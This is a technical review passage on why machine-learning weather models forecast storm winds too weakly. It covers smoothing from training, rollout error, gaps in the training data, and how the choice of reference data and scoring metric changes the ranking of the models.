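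In a second experiment, *Efficient Fine-Tuning of 37-Level GraphCast with the Canadian Global Deterministic Analysis* (Subich, 2025) adapted the full quarter-degree GraphCast model to the analyses of Canada's weather service, using data from July 2019 to December 2021. Training began with single six-hour steps, then used rollouts of 12 hours, one day, two days and three days. A control run went through the same stages with ERA5 data.

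Subich then compared five-day forecasts of 850 hPa temperature from the different training stages. In both runs, the forecasts became smoother and their coherence rose as training went on. The version trained on single six-hour steps stayed fairly sharp, and the increase in smoothing was especially clear between the two-day and three-day stages. Both runs started from a GraphCast that had already gone through three-day training, so returning to single steps probably undoes part of the smoothing.

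The Canadian run shows why developers accept the tradeoff. Between the six-hour and three-day stages, the error in 500 hPa height fell by 3% at day 1, 8% at day 5 and 6% at day 10. From the one-day stage to the three-day stage, the day-5 error fell by 3% while the day-1 error hardly changed. This pattern is what one would expect if much of the improvement came from smoothing. Subich says of an earlier stage that it isn't clear whether such gains come from correcting systematic errors or from unwanted smoothing.

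More smoothing doesn't guarantee lower error on new weather, though. In the ERA5 control run, the three-day version's day-5 height error was 3% higher than the two-day version's when tested on 2023. Subich suspects that the model overfitted, learning peculiarities of its two and a half years of training data. He suggests that smoothing may make overfitting easier, because a smooth field has fewer independent details to fit.

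The Canadian version also smoothed more than the ERA5 version. At wavelengths of about 80 km, it kept a quarter of the true variance at day 5, while the ERA5 version kept half (amplitude ratios of 0.5 and 0.71). The Canadian version also had lower coherence at these scales. Subich and colleagues derived this relationship between lower coherence and greater smoothing for squared error, and here it holds for the same network trained on two different datasets.

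### Running on its own output

In a rollout, each step's errors become part of the next step's input, so small errors can compound. If a network multiplies the strength of short waves by 0.98 at every step, only 45% of their strength is left after the 40 six-hour steps of a ten-day forecast, and the forecast loses its fine detail. If the factor is 1.02, their strength more than doubles and the forecast fills with noise. Either error would barely change the score of a single six-hour forecast. The actual changes don't follow such a simple rule, because the real atmosphere constantly creates new small-scale detail out of larger motions.

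In the Canadian fine-tuning, training on 12-hour rollouts lowered the loss over 12 hours by only 0.5% but the loss over three days by 5%. The reverse happened at the start of the ERA5 control run. Single-step training eventually pushed the six-hour loss below its starting value, while the three-day loss stayed above where it had begun. Subich calls this "de-tuning", meaning that the model lost some of the corrections that help in longer forecasts.

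Multi-step training reduces noise because its loss includes the errors that early flaws cause several steps later. But noise and real detail in the wrong place both have low coherence with the truth, so a squared-error loss rewards the network for removing both. This explains fairly well why multi-step training removes real detail along with noise. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* avoided multi-step training for this reason, to keep fast-changing clouds.

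The same work provides evidence on what causes smoothing in single-step training. One version of the model received only satellite images, and another also received large-scale weather fields such as wind and temperature. The satellite-only version smoothed more at all lead times and added noise at scales of about 50 km. Better information about the present weather therefore seems to reduce both smoothing and noise, at least for clouds a few hours ahead.

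A forecast can also be both too smooth and too noisy. The Bris forecasts of storm Poly had winds that were far too weak, but they also contained fine-scale noise. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* found that this noise grew with lead time and altitude. Such noise can disturb the balance between pressure differences and the Earth's rotation that largely governs winds well above the ground. Adding power at small scales therefore doesn't necessarily restore the missing storm winds.

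### Accumulated error, input shift and displacement

Researchers use "accumulated", "cumulative" and "compounding" error for several different faults. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) applies the idea to a slow drift in the average forecast, which forecasters can correct by subtracting the mean error of past forecasts. *Hierarchical Graph Networks for Accurate Weather Forecasting via Lightweight Training* (2025) attributes a rapid loss of fidelity in a 13-day temperature forecast to "compounding error". In the cloud experiments, the smoothing compounds, and subtracting a mean error can't restore a storm that has faded.

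"Pattern shift" is not a standard term in this field, and it could mean two unrelated things. One is pattern displacement, where a forecast storm is in a different place from the storm that occurred. The other is input shift, where the states a model receives no longer resemble its training data. A sharp storm forecast 200 km too far east is displaced, but it may be an ordinary input because ERA5 contains many similar storms in similar places. A storm in the right place may still be an unfamiliar input if its central pressure is normal but its winds are unusually weak.

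Rollouts cause input shift because a model trained on single steps sees only ERA5 states in training but then runs on its own output. Changing the data source can also cause it, and is easier to study. When Subich started the unmodified GraphCast from Canadian analyses, its one-day error in 500 hPa height was 75% higher than from ERA5, with each forecast scored against its own analysis. Fine-tuning on each source cut the gap to 17%, so most of the original gap came from the mismatch. The two sources differed most in stratospheric humidity, far above any storm's surface winds. The experiment shows that input shift can seriously reduce accuracy, but not that it weakens extreme winds.

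*Long-Range Distillation* separates input shift from accumulated error in another way. Its model was trained on 10,000 years of simulated climate and covers a long lead time in a single step, so it has no long rollout to accumulate errors. Correcting the mean error helped when the model forecast real weather from ERA5, but not when it forecast more of the simulated climate. The developers attribute this to differences between the simulation and ERA5. A model can therefore drift because of its inputs even when accumulated error is negligible.

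In the most extreme rollout test, *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on their own output, in most cases for two simulated years (2,920 six-hour steps). Some models became too smooth, some stayed realistic, and others filled with small-scale noise. In 500 hPa height, GraphCast had too much power at scales below 400 km after 10 days, and AIFS after 15. In the west–east wind at 10 metres, FourCastNet, an early NVIDIA model, was the first to show this excess, on day 15. GraphCast showed it only on day 636, and AIFS never did.

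Excess small-scale power is therefore mostly not a problem for surface wind within a ten-day forecast, and weak storm winds are the more immediate concern. However, Lehmann and colleagues saw local artefacts in GraphCast's 10-metre wind that their measure missed because the affected areas were too small to change the global spectrum.

They also added strong random noise to the starting states. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and then produced realistic weather, and Aurora did so even when the starting state was a picture of a cat. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but settled into unrealistic fields, and GraphCast's error grew exponentially. The stable models thus pull unfamiliar inputs back towards familiar weather. A network that removes noise this thoroughly may also remove some real fine detail, but the noise test doesn't establish that.

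### What the design of the network adds

Some small-scale faults have causes other than the loss function and the rollout. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details*, which introduced the Mosaic model, distinguishes three ways data-driven models distort fine detail.

Spectral damping is the smoothing described so far, which comes from training a single forecast towards an average.

Aliasing comes from the network's internal grid. Many networks save computing time by converting the weather data to a coarser grid before processing it. A grid with points 100 km apart cannot represent a wave 150 km long, and a wave sampled at those points looks exactly like one 300 km long. When the network converts its result back to the fine grid, the aliased waves can reappear as false small-scale detail.

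Residual leakage can occur when a network adds a predicted change to the present state, as GraphCast does. Any noise already in that state passes into the next one unless the predicted change exactly cancels it. A network that predicts the next state directly doesn't carry the noise over this way.

The developers tested the second and third faults by changing one feature of Mosaic at a time. Mosaic-C starts with a coarser internal grid, and Mosaic-R predicts the change in state instead of the next state. The table compares their 10-metre wind speeds with ERA5 at a lead time of 24 hours, for the shortest waves the 1.5-degree test grid can represent (about 330 km). The results are averages over 720 starting times in 2020.

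| Model | Type | Power relative to ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stormer | Single forecast | 0.24 |
| ArchesWeather-Mx4 | Single forecast | 0.47 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | Ensemble | 0.96 |
| Mosaic | Ensemble | 0.97 |
| Mosaic-R | Mosaic, predicting the change | 1.00 |
| Mosaic-C | Mosaic, coarser internal grid | 1.02 |

The two altered versions are at least as close to the ideal value of 1 as Mosaic. The developers fault them because their spectrum turns upwards at the shortest waves, when it should stay level. This upturn is a reasonable sign of false detail, but a power ratio can't confirm it. Coherence would be a better test because it would show whether the extra waves are in the right places.

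The altered designs changed the power by 3 to 5 percentage points, while the single-forecast models lost 53% and 76% of it. At one day ahead, the choice between a single forecast and an ensemble therefore seems to matter far more than these two design features. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the single-forecast models also differ from Mosaic in other ways. The models in this test take 24-hour steps, so the table covers only one step and can't show how leakage builds up over a rollout.

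Lehmann and colleagues retrained small versions of Aurora and SFNO with different designs and found that predicting the next state directly was one of the features that kept long rollouts stable. Their experiments also showed that one-step error is a poor guide to long rollouts. Removing the connections that carry information past parts of the network raised one-step validation error by only about 5% in SFNO and 11% in Aurora, but SFNO stopped reproducing the seasonal cycle of temperature after 78 days and Aurora after 8.

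Lam and colleagues found false peaks in GraphCast's spectrum at wavelengths of about 100 km, which they attribute to the model's conversion between the forecast grid and its internal mesh at every step. The peaks were most visible in 500 hPa height and appeared to grow with lead time.

A coarse internal grid can also reduce ensemble spread. Brenowitz and colleagues trained five versions of SFNO, whose first layer coarsened the input by factors from 6 to 1 (no coarsening). The versions with finer internal grids had more spread relative to error in their lagged ensembles, but they weren't significantly more accurate. The version without coarsening took 89 hours to train, compared with 7 to 8 hours for the others. In Mosaic-C, by contrast, a coarser grid added power, so the effect of an internal grid is hard to predict without testing the specific model.

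### Storms missing from the training data

A model may also forecast a storm too weakly because its training data contain none that strong. Researchers call such events gray swans, which *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* defines as extremes that are physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains none. Ordinary testing on later years gives little information about how well a model forecasts them, because the storms in those years may be no stronger than those in the training data.

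In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues created artificial gray swans by withholding intense storms from the training data. They trained separate versions of FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version learned from all the data. Others learned without Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, which have sustained winds of about 50 m/s or more. Some of these versions excluded the storms worldwide, and others only from the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. The researchers then tested the models on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with winds of at least 70 m/s.

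All versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so the usual average scores did not reveal the problem. But the version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. According to ForecastWatch's *AI models struggle with extreme weather events*, it consistently predicted a Category 2 hurricane instead, about the strongest kind left in its training data. The versions that lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin did better, and showed some ability to apply what they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

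Missing storms in the training data are a different cause from the smoothing that grows with lead time. All versions used the same kind of network, so the missing storms are the obvious explanation for the difference between them. Smoothing can weaken even a common type of storm, but it should disappear if the starting data fully determine the outcome. A model trained without Category 5 storms could still fail in that case, because it hasn't learned how they develop. A loss function that keeps forecasts sharp would address the smoothing but wouldn't supply the missing examples, and every member of an ensemble could have the same gap.

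In a real forecast the two causes can act together, so weak winds alone don't show which is responsible, but the way the error changes with lead time offers a clue. If the winds are accurate one day ahead but too weak by day 5, the model can represent the storm, and uncertainty or the rollout is the more likely cause. If a record-strength storm starts at a realistic intensity and the model weakens it within the first day, a lack of similar training examples becomes more plausible, although a coarse grid or weak winds in ERA5 could have the same effect.

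The experiment used only one, fairly old model. Hassanzadeh extends the conclusion to newer models, including GraphCast, GenCast and Aurora. In Smart Cities Dive's *Can AI accurately predict weather?* (2026), he argues that about 40 years of data is too little for them to predict unseen events reliably. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) treats the question as open for data-driven models in general. The study withheld the 96 most extreme rainfall events, including Hurricane Harvey, to test whether its own model could generate storms beyond its training data.

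Better training examples may help even without a finer grid. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as atmospheric analyses. Its intensity forecasts beat those of HAFS, a specialised US hurricane model, although its input grid is coarser than that of global models. WeatherNext Cyclones is also probabilistic, so its success can't be attributed to the database alone, but it shows that a model with a coarse input grid can forecast a cyclone's peak wind accurately.

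## Verification over many storms: how much wind is missing

The training experiments isolate causes of weak winds. To measure how much wind a typical storm forecast lacks, researchers compare forecasts of many storms with records of what happened. Dacre and colleagues did this over a whole winter for midlatitude cyclones, the low-pressure systems that bring gales to Europe and North America.

### One winter, seven models

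Dacre and colleagues ran Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FengWu, AIFS, Aurora, FuXi and FourCastNetv2 (NVIDIA's successor to FourCastNet) once a day from 1 October 2023 to 31 March 2024. That gave 183 ten-day forecasts per model, which they compared with HRES. ECMWF's operational analysis for the same months contains 1,008 midlatitude cyclones in the Northern Hemisphere, which they located with a tracking program that uses the rotation of the wind about 1.5 km up. They counted a forecast cyclone as the same storm if it stayed within 4° (about 440 km) of the cyclone in the analysis for the first 24 hours. HRES captured 70% of the cyclones and the data-driven models 63–71%.

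The data-driven models forecast the tracks about as well as HRES. By day 10 the average position error exceeded 1,100 km for every model. AIFS and FuXi were more accurate than HRES between days 4 and 8. FengWu, Aurora and FuXi moved storms too slowly from day 4 on.

The data-driven models did worse on strength. A central pressure that is too high means a storm that is too shallow, so all their biases are towards weak storms.

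| Model | Typical peak-wind error, day 10 | Peak-wind bias | Central-pressure bias, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 3–4 m/s | None | Close to zero up to day 8 |
| Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, AIFS, FourCastNetv2 | 4–5 m/s | Too weak | Less than 5 hPa too high |
| FengWu, Aurora | About 10 m/s | Too weak | About 10 hPa too high |
| FuXi | Error doubles at day 5, rising by 3 m/s | Too weak | About 10 hPa too high |

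Every data-driven model already had a peak-wind error of 2–3 m/s after six hours, mostly because its winds were too weak. For the four models in the second row, this first-step error was about half of the ten-day error. Not all of the later growth comes from smoothing, since HRES's error also grew, without any bias, as storms became harder to predict. The clearest signs of weakening with lead time come from FengWu and Aurora, whose wind errors grew faster and faster, and from FuXi.

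FuXi's jump comes just as the forecast passes from its first network to its second, and Dacre and colleagues think this handover probably caused it. The atmosphere does not suddenly become less predictable at day 5, so the jump has to come from the model. Such a jump would be expected if the second network, which is tuned for later days, has learned to give smoother forecasts.

For periods when the peak wind exceeded 21 m/s (a strong gale), the errors were larger still, though few such cases remained after day 3 or 4. The sample shrinks with lead time, from over 3,000 matched cases on day 2 to fewer than 500 by day 7, because Dacre and colleagues counted only storms that existed at the start or formed within three days. Figures for the second week therefore wouldn't be meaningful, and even those for days 7–10 describe unusually long-lived storms. When a storm becomes too weak for the tracking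 program to follow, it also stops adding to the error, which could make the worst models look better than they are.

### Wind that was missing from the start

Much of the early shortfall arises because the strongest cyclone winds are weaker in ERA5 than in the operational analysis. Dacre and colleagues started the data-driven models from ERA5, which has a grid spacing of about 31 km, and scored them against the operational analysis, which has a spacing of 9 km. When they scored the same forecasts against ERA5, the peak-wind errors were typically 1.5–3 m/s smaller at all lead times. That difference is a rough measure of how much weaker ERA5's strongest cyclone winds are.

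ERA5's grid is too coarse to represent a narrow band of strong wind at full strength, so a network trained on ERA5 learns winds that are too weak. Training the network to produce sharper forecasts cannot fix this, because even a perfect copy of ERA5 would have the same weak winds.

The weak winds in ERA5 explain only part of the shortfall. Even when scored against ERA5, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, AIFS and, up to day 5, FuXi were 1–1.5 m/s too weak, although their typical errors were similar to those of HRES against its own analysis. The shortfall was about 1 m/s even at six hours. FengWu, Aurora and FourCastNetv2 had larger shortfalls. So for the average winter storm in the better models, ERA5's weak winds seem to matter at least as much as anything the network does during the forecast.

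Even a shortfall of 1–1.5 m/s matters, because wind damage rises steeply with speed. If damage is proportional to the cube of the wind speed, forecasting 23.5 m/s for a 25 m/s wind understates the damage by 17%. If damage is instead proportional to the cube of the excess over a threshold, say 20 m/s, the same forecast understates it by two thirds.

Unlike the wind bias, the central pressure bias was the same whichever reference Dacre and colleagues used, so the coarse grid is probably not why the forecast lows are too shallow. A pressure low is much broader than the band of strongest wind, and a 31 km grid represents it fairly well. The pressure bias is therefore a clearer sign than the wind bias that storms weaken during the forecast.

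HRES showed no wind bias, but it was verified against an analysis made with the same physics-based model on the same grid, so any weakness common to both would not appear as an error. Detecting such a weakness requires a reference made without that model.

### Tropical cyclones against storm records

Tropical cyclones have such a reference. After each storm, hurricane centres review the evidence and compile a "best track", a six-hourly record of the storm's position and maximum one-minute wind. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts from Artificial Intelligence Weather* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) used these records to score more than 1,200 forecasts of Northern Hemisphere storms from May to November 2023. The forecasts came from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet, all started from the analysis of GFS, the US global physics-based model.

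Winds in ECMWF's physics-based forecast (HRES) were about 10 m/s too weak at hour zero and stayed roughly that far off. The forecast would have appeared unbiased if scored against its own analysis. That kind of scoring could also hide an underestimate of winds in midlatitude storms, though probably a smaller one, because their strong winds cover a wider area than the core of a hurricane.

The data-driven models started with the same error as GFS, but their storms then weakened quickly, mostly in the first day. After three days their error levelled off at about 21 m/s (40 knots). The bias was almost as large as the error, so nearly every forecast was too weak. Their storms had started at only 27 m/s on average, so the error may have levelled off because there was little wind left to lose. The four models' intensity forecasts differed from one another less than half as much as those of four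 operational models, so agreement among them is no sign that a forecast is right.

The exceptions were three forecasts in which the first version of FourCastNet produced winds above 250 m/s. DeMaria and colleagues removed them from the sample as obvious failures.

Adjusting the forecasts to the storm's observed current strength, a standard step at the US National Hurricane Center, reduced the errors. The errors were still larger than those of a simple statistical forecast based on the storm's current behaviour and on past storms.

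The models seem to weaken a storm whichever analysis they start from. In the 2025 journal version of their study, DeMaria and colleagues also started the models from ECMWF's analysis, which improved the track forecasts significantly but hardly improved the intensity forecasts. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of AI and NWP models*, found that Pangu-Weather's cyclone intensity depended little on the starting state.

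DeMaria and colleagues argue that ERA5 cannot be the only reason, because the data-driven models' cyclones were weaker than those in ECMWF's forecast after just 12 hours. This suggests another cause but doesn't prove it, since ERA5 has a much coarser grid than ECMWF's operational model and its cyclones may be even weaker than that model's. Separating ERA5's contribution from other causes would require ERA5's own error for the same storms.

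### A vortex that weakens by being misplaced

To see whether squared-error training could explain the rest, DeMaria and colleagues built an idealised cyclone whose wind V depends only on the distance r from the centre:

$$V=V_m\,\frac{r}{r_m}\ \ (r\le r_m),\qquad V=V_m\left(\frac{r_m}{r}\right)^{0.5}\ \ (r>r_m)$$

Here V_m is the maximum wind, initially 27 m/s, and r_m is the radius where it occurs, initially 40 km. They moved the vortex by 15 km, about as much as the models' average track error grows in six hours. Then they found the values of V_m and r_m that minimised the squared difference between the original vortex and the moved one. The best fit was a weaker, wider storm. They put that storm back in the centre and repeated the procedure 28 times to imitate a seven-day forecast.

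The maximum wind fell to a level similar to that in the real forecasts, and the radius of maximum wind had about doubled by day 5. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts of hurricanes Dora and Lee, the winds near the centre also dropped and the ring of strongest wind widened over 24 hours in which both real storms kept a nearly constant strength.

The experiment shows that small position errors are enough to cause a loss of this size, but not that they are the actual cause, because the procedure assumes, rather than tests, that every step of a real rollout blurs the storm again. The idealised storm also weakened more slowly than the forecast storms during the first day. DeMaria and colleagues attribute the faster early loss in the forecasts to a combination of ERA5 and the double penalty.

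### AIFS in the 2025 season

The four models in that test are now old, but the problem persisted in ECMWF's operational model, AIFS Single. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, built a correction for this model using storms from 2016–2024 and tested it on 70 storms from 2025. They also scored the uncorrected forecasts. The table gives the average bias in maximum wind of those uncorrected forecasts, converted to m/s, at lead times from 12 hours to seven days. It also gives the bias of the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts at the lead times for which the center issues them.

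| Storms | AIFS Single | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | −14.8 | – |
| North Atlantic | −20.4 | +0.1 |
| East Pacific | −16.4 | +0.5 |
| Southern Hemisphere | −12.8 | – |
| West Pacific | −11.5 | – |
| North Indian Ocean | −5.6 | – |
| Rapid intensification (Atlantic and East Pacific) | −36.6 | −10.1 |

Rapid intensification is a rise in a storm's maximum wind of at least 15 m/s in 24 hours. The official forecasts had almost no bias over all storms but were 10 m/s too low during rapid intensification. Selecting storms that strengthened unexpectedly makes some shortfall unavoidable, so more than a quarter of AIFS's 37 m/s shortfall probably comes from the choice of cases and the difficulty of predicting them.

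In three example forecasts of strong storms, including Hurricane Melissa, AIFS never predicted winds above tropical-storm strength (33 m/s). If its winds stay below a limit like that, the size of the bias depends mainly on how strong the real storms were. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025 and also the largest bias. The figures of 15 m/s for AIFS and 21 m/s for the older models therefore don't show that AIFS is better, because they come from different storms and lead times.

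ECMWF developers Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that a grid of about 0.25° is too coarse to resolve a cyclone's inner core, and that training a model to produce a single forecast smooths the strongest winds further. The 2025 scores do not show how much each contributes to the missing wind.

ECMWF's physics-based model is an undemanding benchmark for hurricane intensity. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that it had little or no skill in the Atlantic in 2025 and none in the eastern Pacific. Skill here means beating a simple statistical forecast. Even so, ECMWF reports in its newsletter that AIFS generally has larger intensity errors than the physics-based model, because its cyclones are too weak, though its position errors are substantially smaller.

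### Strong winds by region and lead time

Storm-tracking studies cover only the winds around storm centres. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, compared forecasts at every grid point instead. They used 702 forecasts from 2020, started GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from the same ECMWF analysis as HRES, and scored all three models against ERA5 on a 1.5-degree grid.

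For all winds, weak and strong, GraphCast had lower errors than HRES in every region and at every lead time. The table shows how much lower its root-mean-square error was for 10-metre wind.

| Region | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globe | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| Tropics | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| North Atlantic | 9% | 9% | 3% |
| North America | 8% | 7% | 3% |
| Europe | 6% | 4% | 2% |

Olivetti and Messori then scored only the extremes, such as the top 5% of winds in a region, and found the data-driven models' advantage less consistent. In a later review, Messori and colleagues describe the two kinds of model as comparable overall for temperature and wind extremes, with the data-driven models ahead at short lead times and comparatively worse beyond five to seven days. Smoothing should produce this pattern. Regional differences were clearest for temperature, with the data-driven models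 doing best in the tropics and worse at high latitudes.

The test was lenient because winds in the top 5% often occur on ordinary windy days, and because a 1.5-degree grid, with points about 165 km apart, removes most of a storm's peak before scoring. The study is therefore good evidence about broad areas of strong wind, but it can't show how many metres per second too low the forecasts are in the worst storms.

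Messori and colleagues later found similarly mixed results for AIFS. In a 2025 study, AIFS beat HRES for wind and temperature extremes at many locations, but HRES had lower errors at many points on land, especially at longer lead times. In a 2026 study of economic value, HRES gave more false alarms than AIFS but caught more of the extremes, so it was worth more to users who can protect themselves cheaply.

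### How much detail the forecasts keep

Benchmarks of physical realism measure the smoothing directly. The table shows the effective resolution of 500 hPa winds from *PhysMetrics.Weather*, which defines it as the scale at which forecasts have 50% less energy than ERA5. The results cover one forecast a day throughout 2020.

| Model | 12 hours | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 112 km | 112 km | 112 km |
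| Pangu-Weather | 269 km | 486 km | 505 km |
| GraphCast | 320 km | 870 km | 1,127 km |
| FuXi | 334 km | 726 km | 3,128 km |
| NeuralGCM | 315 km | 315 km | 315 km |

For HRES and NeuralGCM, the values are the limits of the grids, so neither model passed the 50% threshold at any scale tested. Google's NeuralGCM combines a solver for the equations of motion with neural networks and runs on a coarser grid of 0.7 degrees. Pangu-Weather lost most of its detail before day 5 and little after that, while GraphCast kept getting smoother.

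FuXi changed most between days 5 and 10, after the handover between its networks. It lost energy at scales up to 3,000 km but had too much at the finest scales, which *PhysMetrics.Weather* interprets as possible grid-point noise. Its winds also stopped matching its pressure field. By day 10, the mismatch between its winds and those implied by the balance between pressure differences and the Earth's rotation was 29 m/s larger than in ERA5, compared with about 2 m/s larger for GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

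How much a model smooths is only loosely related to how weak its storms are. GraphCast's effective resolution at day 10 was more than twice as coarse as Pangu-Weather's, yet Dacre and colleagues found peak-wind errors of 4–5 m/s for both. The spectrum describes the whole globe at a height of 5.5 km, whereas a storm's peak wind is a single value near the surface, so a spectrum can confirm that a model smooths but is a poor guide to how much wind a particular storm will lack.

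### When the reference changes the ranking

*ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of reference matters. It compares six data-driven models and GFS on 125 tropical cyclones that made landfall between 2022 and 2025. One score measures how closely the winds circling within 150 km of the storm's centre match those in ERA5, with 100 as a perfect match. Aurora scored 87, GraphCast 83 and Pangu-Weather 80, while GFS scored 63, the lowest of all.

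DeMaria and colleagues had found the reverse when they compared forecasts with storm records, with GFS predicting intensity much better than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The two studies measure different things at different heights, but the choice of reference data probably explains much of the reversal. ERA5's cyclones are too weak, so scoring against ERA5 penalizes a model whose cyclones have stronger, more realistic cores. Wang and colleagues say that their scores do not measure real cyclone intensity.

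They also rescored GFS against its own analyses. This raised its overall score for tropical cyclones, which covers temperature and moisture as well as wind, from about 42 to 50. The data-driven models scored higher, at 54–62, but they still had the advantage of starting from ERA5 and being scored against it.

Extra detail can count as an error in the same way. In *PhysMetrics.Weather*, the HRES spectrum at 12 hours differed more from ERA5's than NeuralGCM's did, because HRES has more fine-scale energy than ERA5.

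Weather station observations are independent of all the models' grids, and the data-driven models score less well against them. Messori and colleagues cite a study of California in which data-driven models were about as accurate as GFS and HRES for 10-metre wind, but clearly less accurate than a high-resolution regional model. They recommend starting all models from the same state and scoring them against independent observations. Such scoring is difficult for winter storms because the strongest winds in Dacre and colleagues' sample were over the North Atlantic and North Pacific, where there are few stations.

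## Why studies of extreme winds rank the models differently

The choice of score, like the choice of reference data, can reverse a ranking. The clearest case is record-breaking wind. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, 2026) found HRES more accurate than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost all lead times. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, 2026) compared the same four models in the same year, 2020, and found that GraphCast beat HRES on records at every lead time they tested.

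### Record winds in 2020

For each land grid cell and calendar month, Zhang and colleagues took the highest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the record. Winds in ERA5 exceeded these records 53,345 times in 2020, compared with 162,751 heat records and 32,991 cold records. One storm can break the record in many neighbouring cells, so the number of separate wind events is much smaller.

The data-driven models had lower errors than HRES across all winds at nearly all lead times, but HRES had lower errors for record-breaking winds, with the largest advantage at short lead times. The data-driven models forecast too few records, and they underestimated the wind more the further it exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap near the strongest wind in the training data.

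A shortfall that grows as the real wind rises is weak evidence for a cap on forecast wind speed. Even a full-strength forecast tends to fall further short in stronger winds, and a damped forecast falls short by even more. The wide gap at short lead times is better evidence that the models have trouble with unfamiliar winds, because there is little uncertainty to average over that early.

The choice of reference data complicates this result too. Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against its own analysis and the data-driven models against ERA5. They repeated the test with ECMWF's analysis as the common reference, using versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from it, and HRES still scored better. But the analysis contained 338,235 wind records, more than six times as many as ERA5. The thresholds still came from ERA5, so many of these records probably reflect the analysis's finer grid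 rather than unprecedented storms.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Zhang and colleagues' main error score covers only the cases in which a record occurred, so it does not penalize false alarms. In the earlier example, a storm brings 30 m/s to one of four cells and leaves 10 m/s in the others. A forecast of 30 m/s in all four cells has a total squared error of 1,200, twice that of a sharp guess. If we score only the cell that the storm hits, its error is zero.

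Scoring only the cases where an extreme occurred rewards forecasts that predict extremes too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. For example, if winds above 25 m/s average 28 m/s, forecasting 28 m/s every day gives the best expected score.

HRES does not forecast storms every day, but this kind of scoring also favours it in a less obvious way. As before, let σ be the forecast's standard deviation and ρ its correlation with the truth, on a scale where the truth has a standard deviation of 1. For normally distributed values, the expected squared error when the truth turns out to be y is

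$$y^2(1-\sigma\rho)^2+\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$$

The table compares two forecasts that both correlate with the truth at 0.8.

| Forecast | Squared error, all cases | Squared error when the truth is 3 standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength (σ = 1) | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Damped (σ = 0.8) | 0.36 | 1.40 |

The damped forecast is slightly better overall, but its squared error on the extremes is almost twice as large. The two forecasts contain the same amount of information, so a reversal like the one Zhang and colleagues found can occur even if both models predict storms equally well.

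Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran a test that selected cases by forecast instead of outcome. They scored only the cases in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES again had the lower error. But this sample leaves out every false alarm that only HRES gave.

### One set of forecasts, three scores

In an October 2026 study, Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, tested whether the scores explain the conflict. They compared HRES with operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora at 708 starting times in 2022, a year not used to train any of the data-driven models. All four models started from the same ECMWF analyses, and the researchers scored them against those analyses on a quarter-degree grid, at lead times of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days. They used Zhang and colleagues' definition of records and again used land points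 outside Antarctica. The shared reference removes one source of disagreement, though it may slightly favour HRES, because ECMWF uses the same physics-based model to make both the analyses and the HRES forecasts.

They scored the records in three ways. In the formulas below, x is the forecast wind, y the actual wind and t the record.

The **outcome-weighted squared error** is the average error over the cases in which a record occurred, as in Zhang and colleagues' main test:

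$$\text{average of }(x-y)^2\text{ over cases with }y>t$$

The **threshold-weighted squared error** covers all cases but counts only errors that involve winds above the record:

$$s=\begin{cases}(x-y)^2 & \text{hit}\\(y-t)^2 & \text{miss}\\(x-t)^2+2(x-t)(t-y) & \text{false alarm}\\0 & \text{no record forecast or observed}\end{cases}$$

If the record is 25 m/s, a forecast of 22 m/s when the wind reaches 28 m/s is a miss and gets a penalty of 9. A forecast of 28 m/s when the wind reaches only 22 m/s is a false alarm and gets a penalty of 27, although both forecasts are wrong by 6 m/s. The penalty for a miss depends only on the actual wind, so a forecast of 10 m/s would also get 9 in the first case, which makes the score very lenient towards forecasts that are too weak.

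The **threshold-weighted potential CRPS** first turns each single forecast into a probability distribution F, using the outcomes that followed similar forecasts. It then compares that distribution with the actual wind, but only above the record:

$$\int_t^\infty \big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 if the actual wind is at or below z, and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the distributions separately for each model, grid point and lead time, requiring that a higher forecast never imply a lower chance of strong wind. The score therefore depends on how a model orders its forecasts relative to the recorded winds, so a model whose winds are all 5 m/s too weak scores the same as it would without that error.

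The models' ranking depended on which score was used. On the outcome-weighted error, HRES was generally best and Pangu-Weather was generally worst. On the threshold-weighted error, Aurora was generally best, and HRES did considerably worse than all three data-driven models at longer lead times. On the potential CRPS, HRES was best at short lead times but had no consistent advantage at longer ones. For wind, the differences between models on this score shrank with lead time.

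### Too few record winds, or in the wrong places

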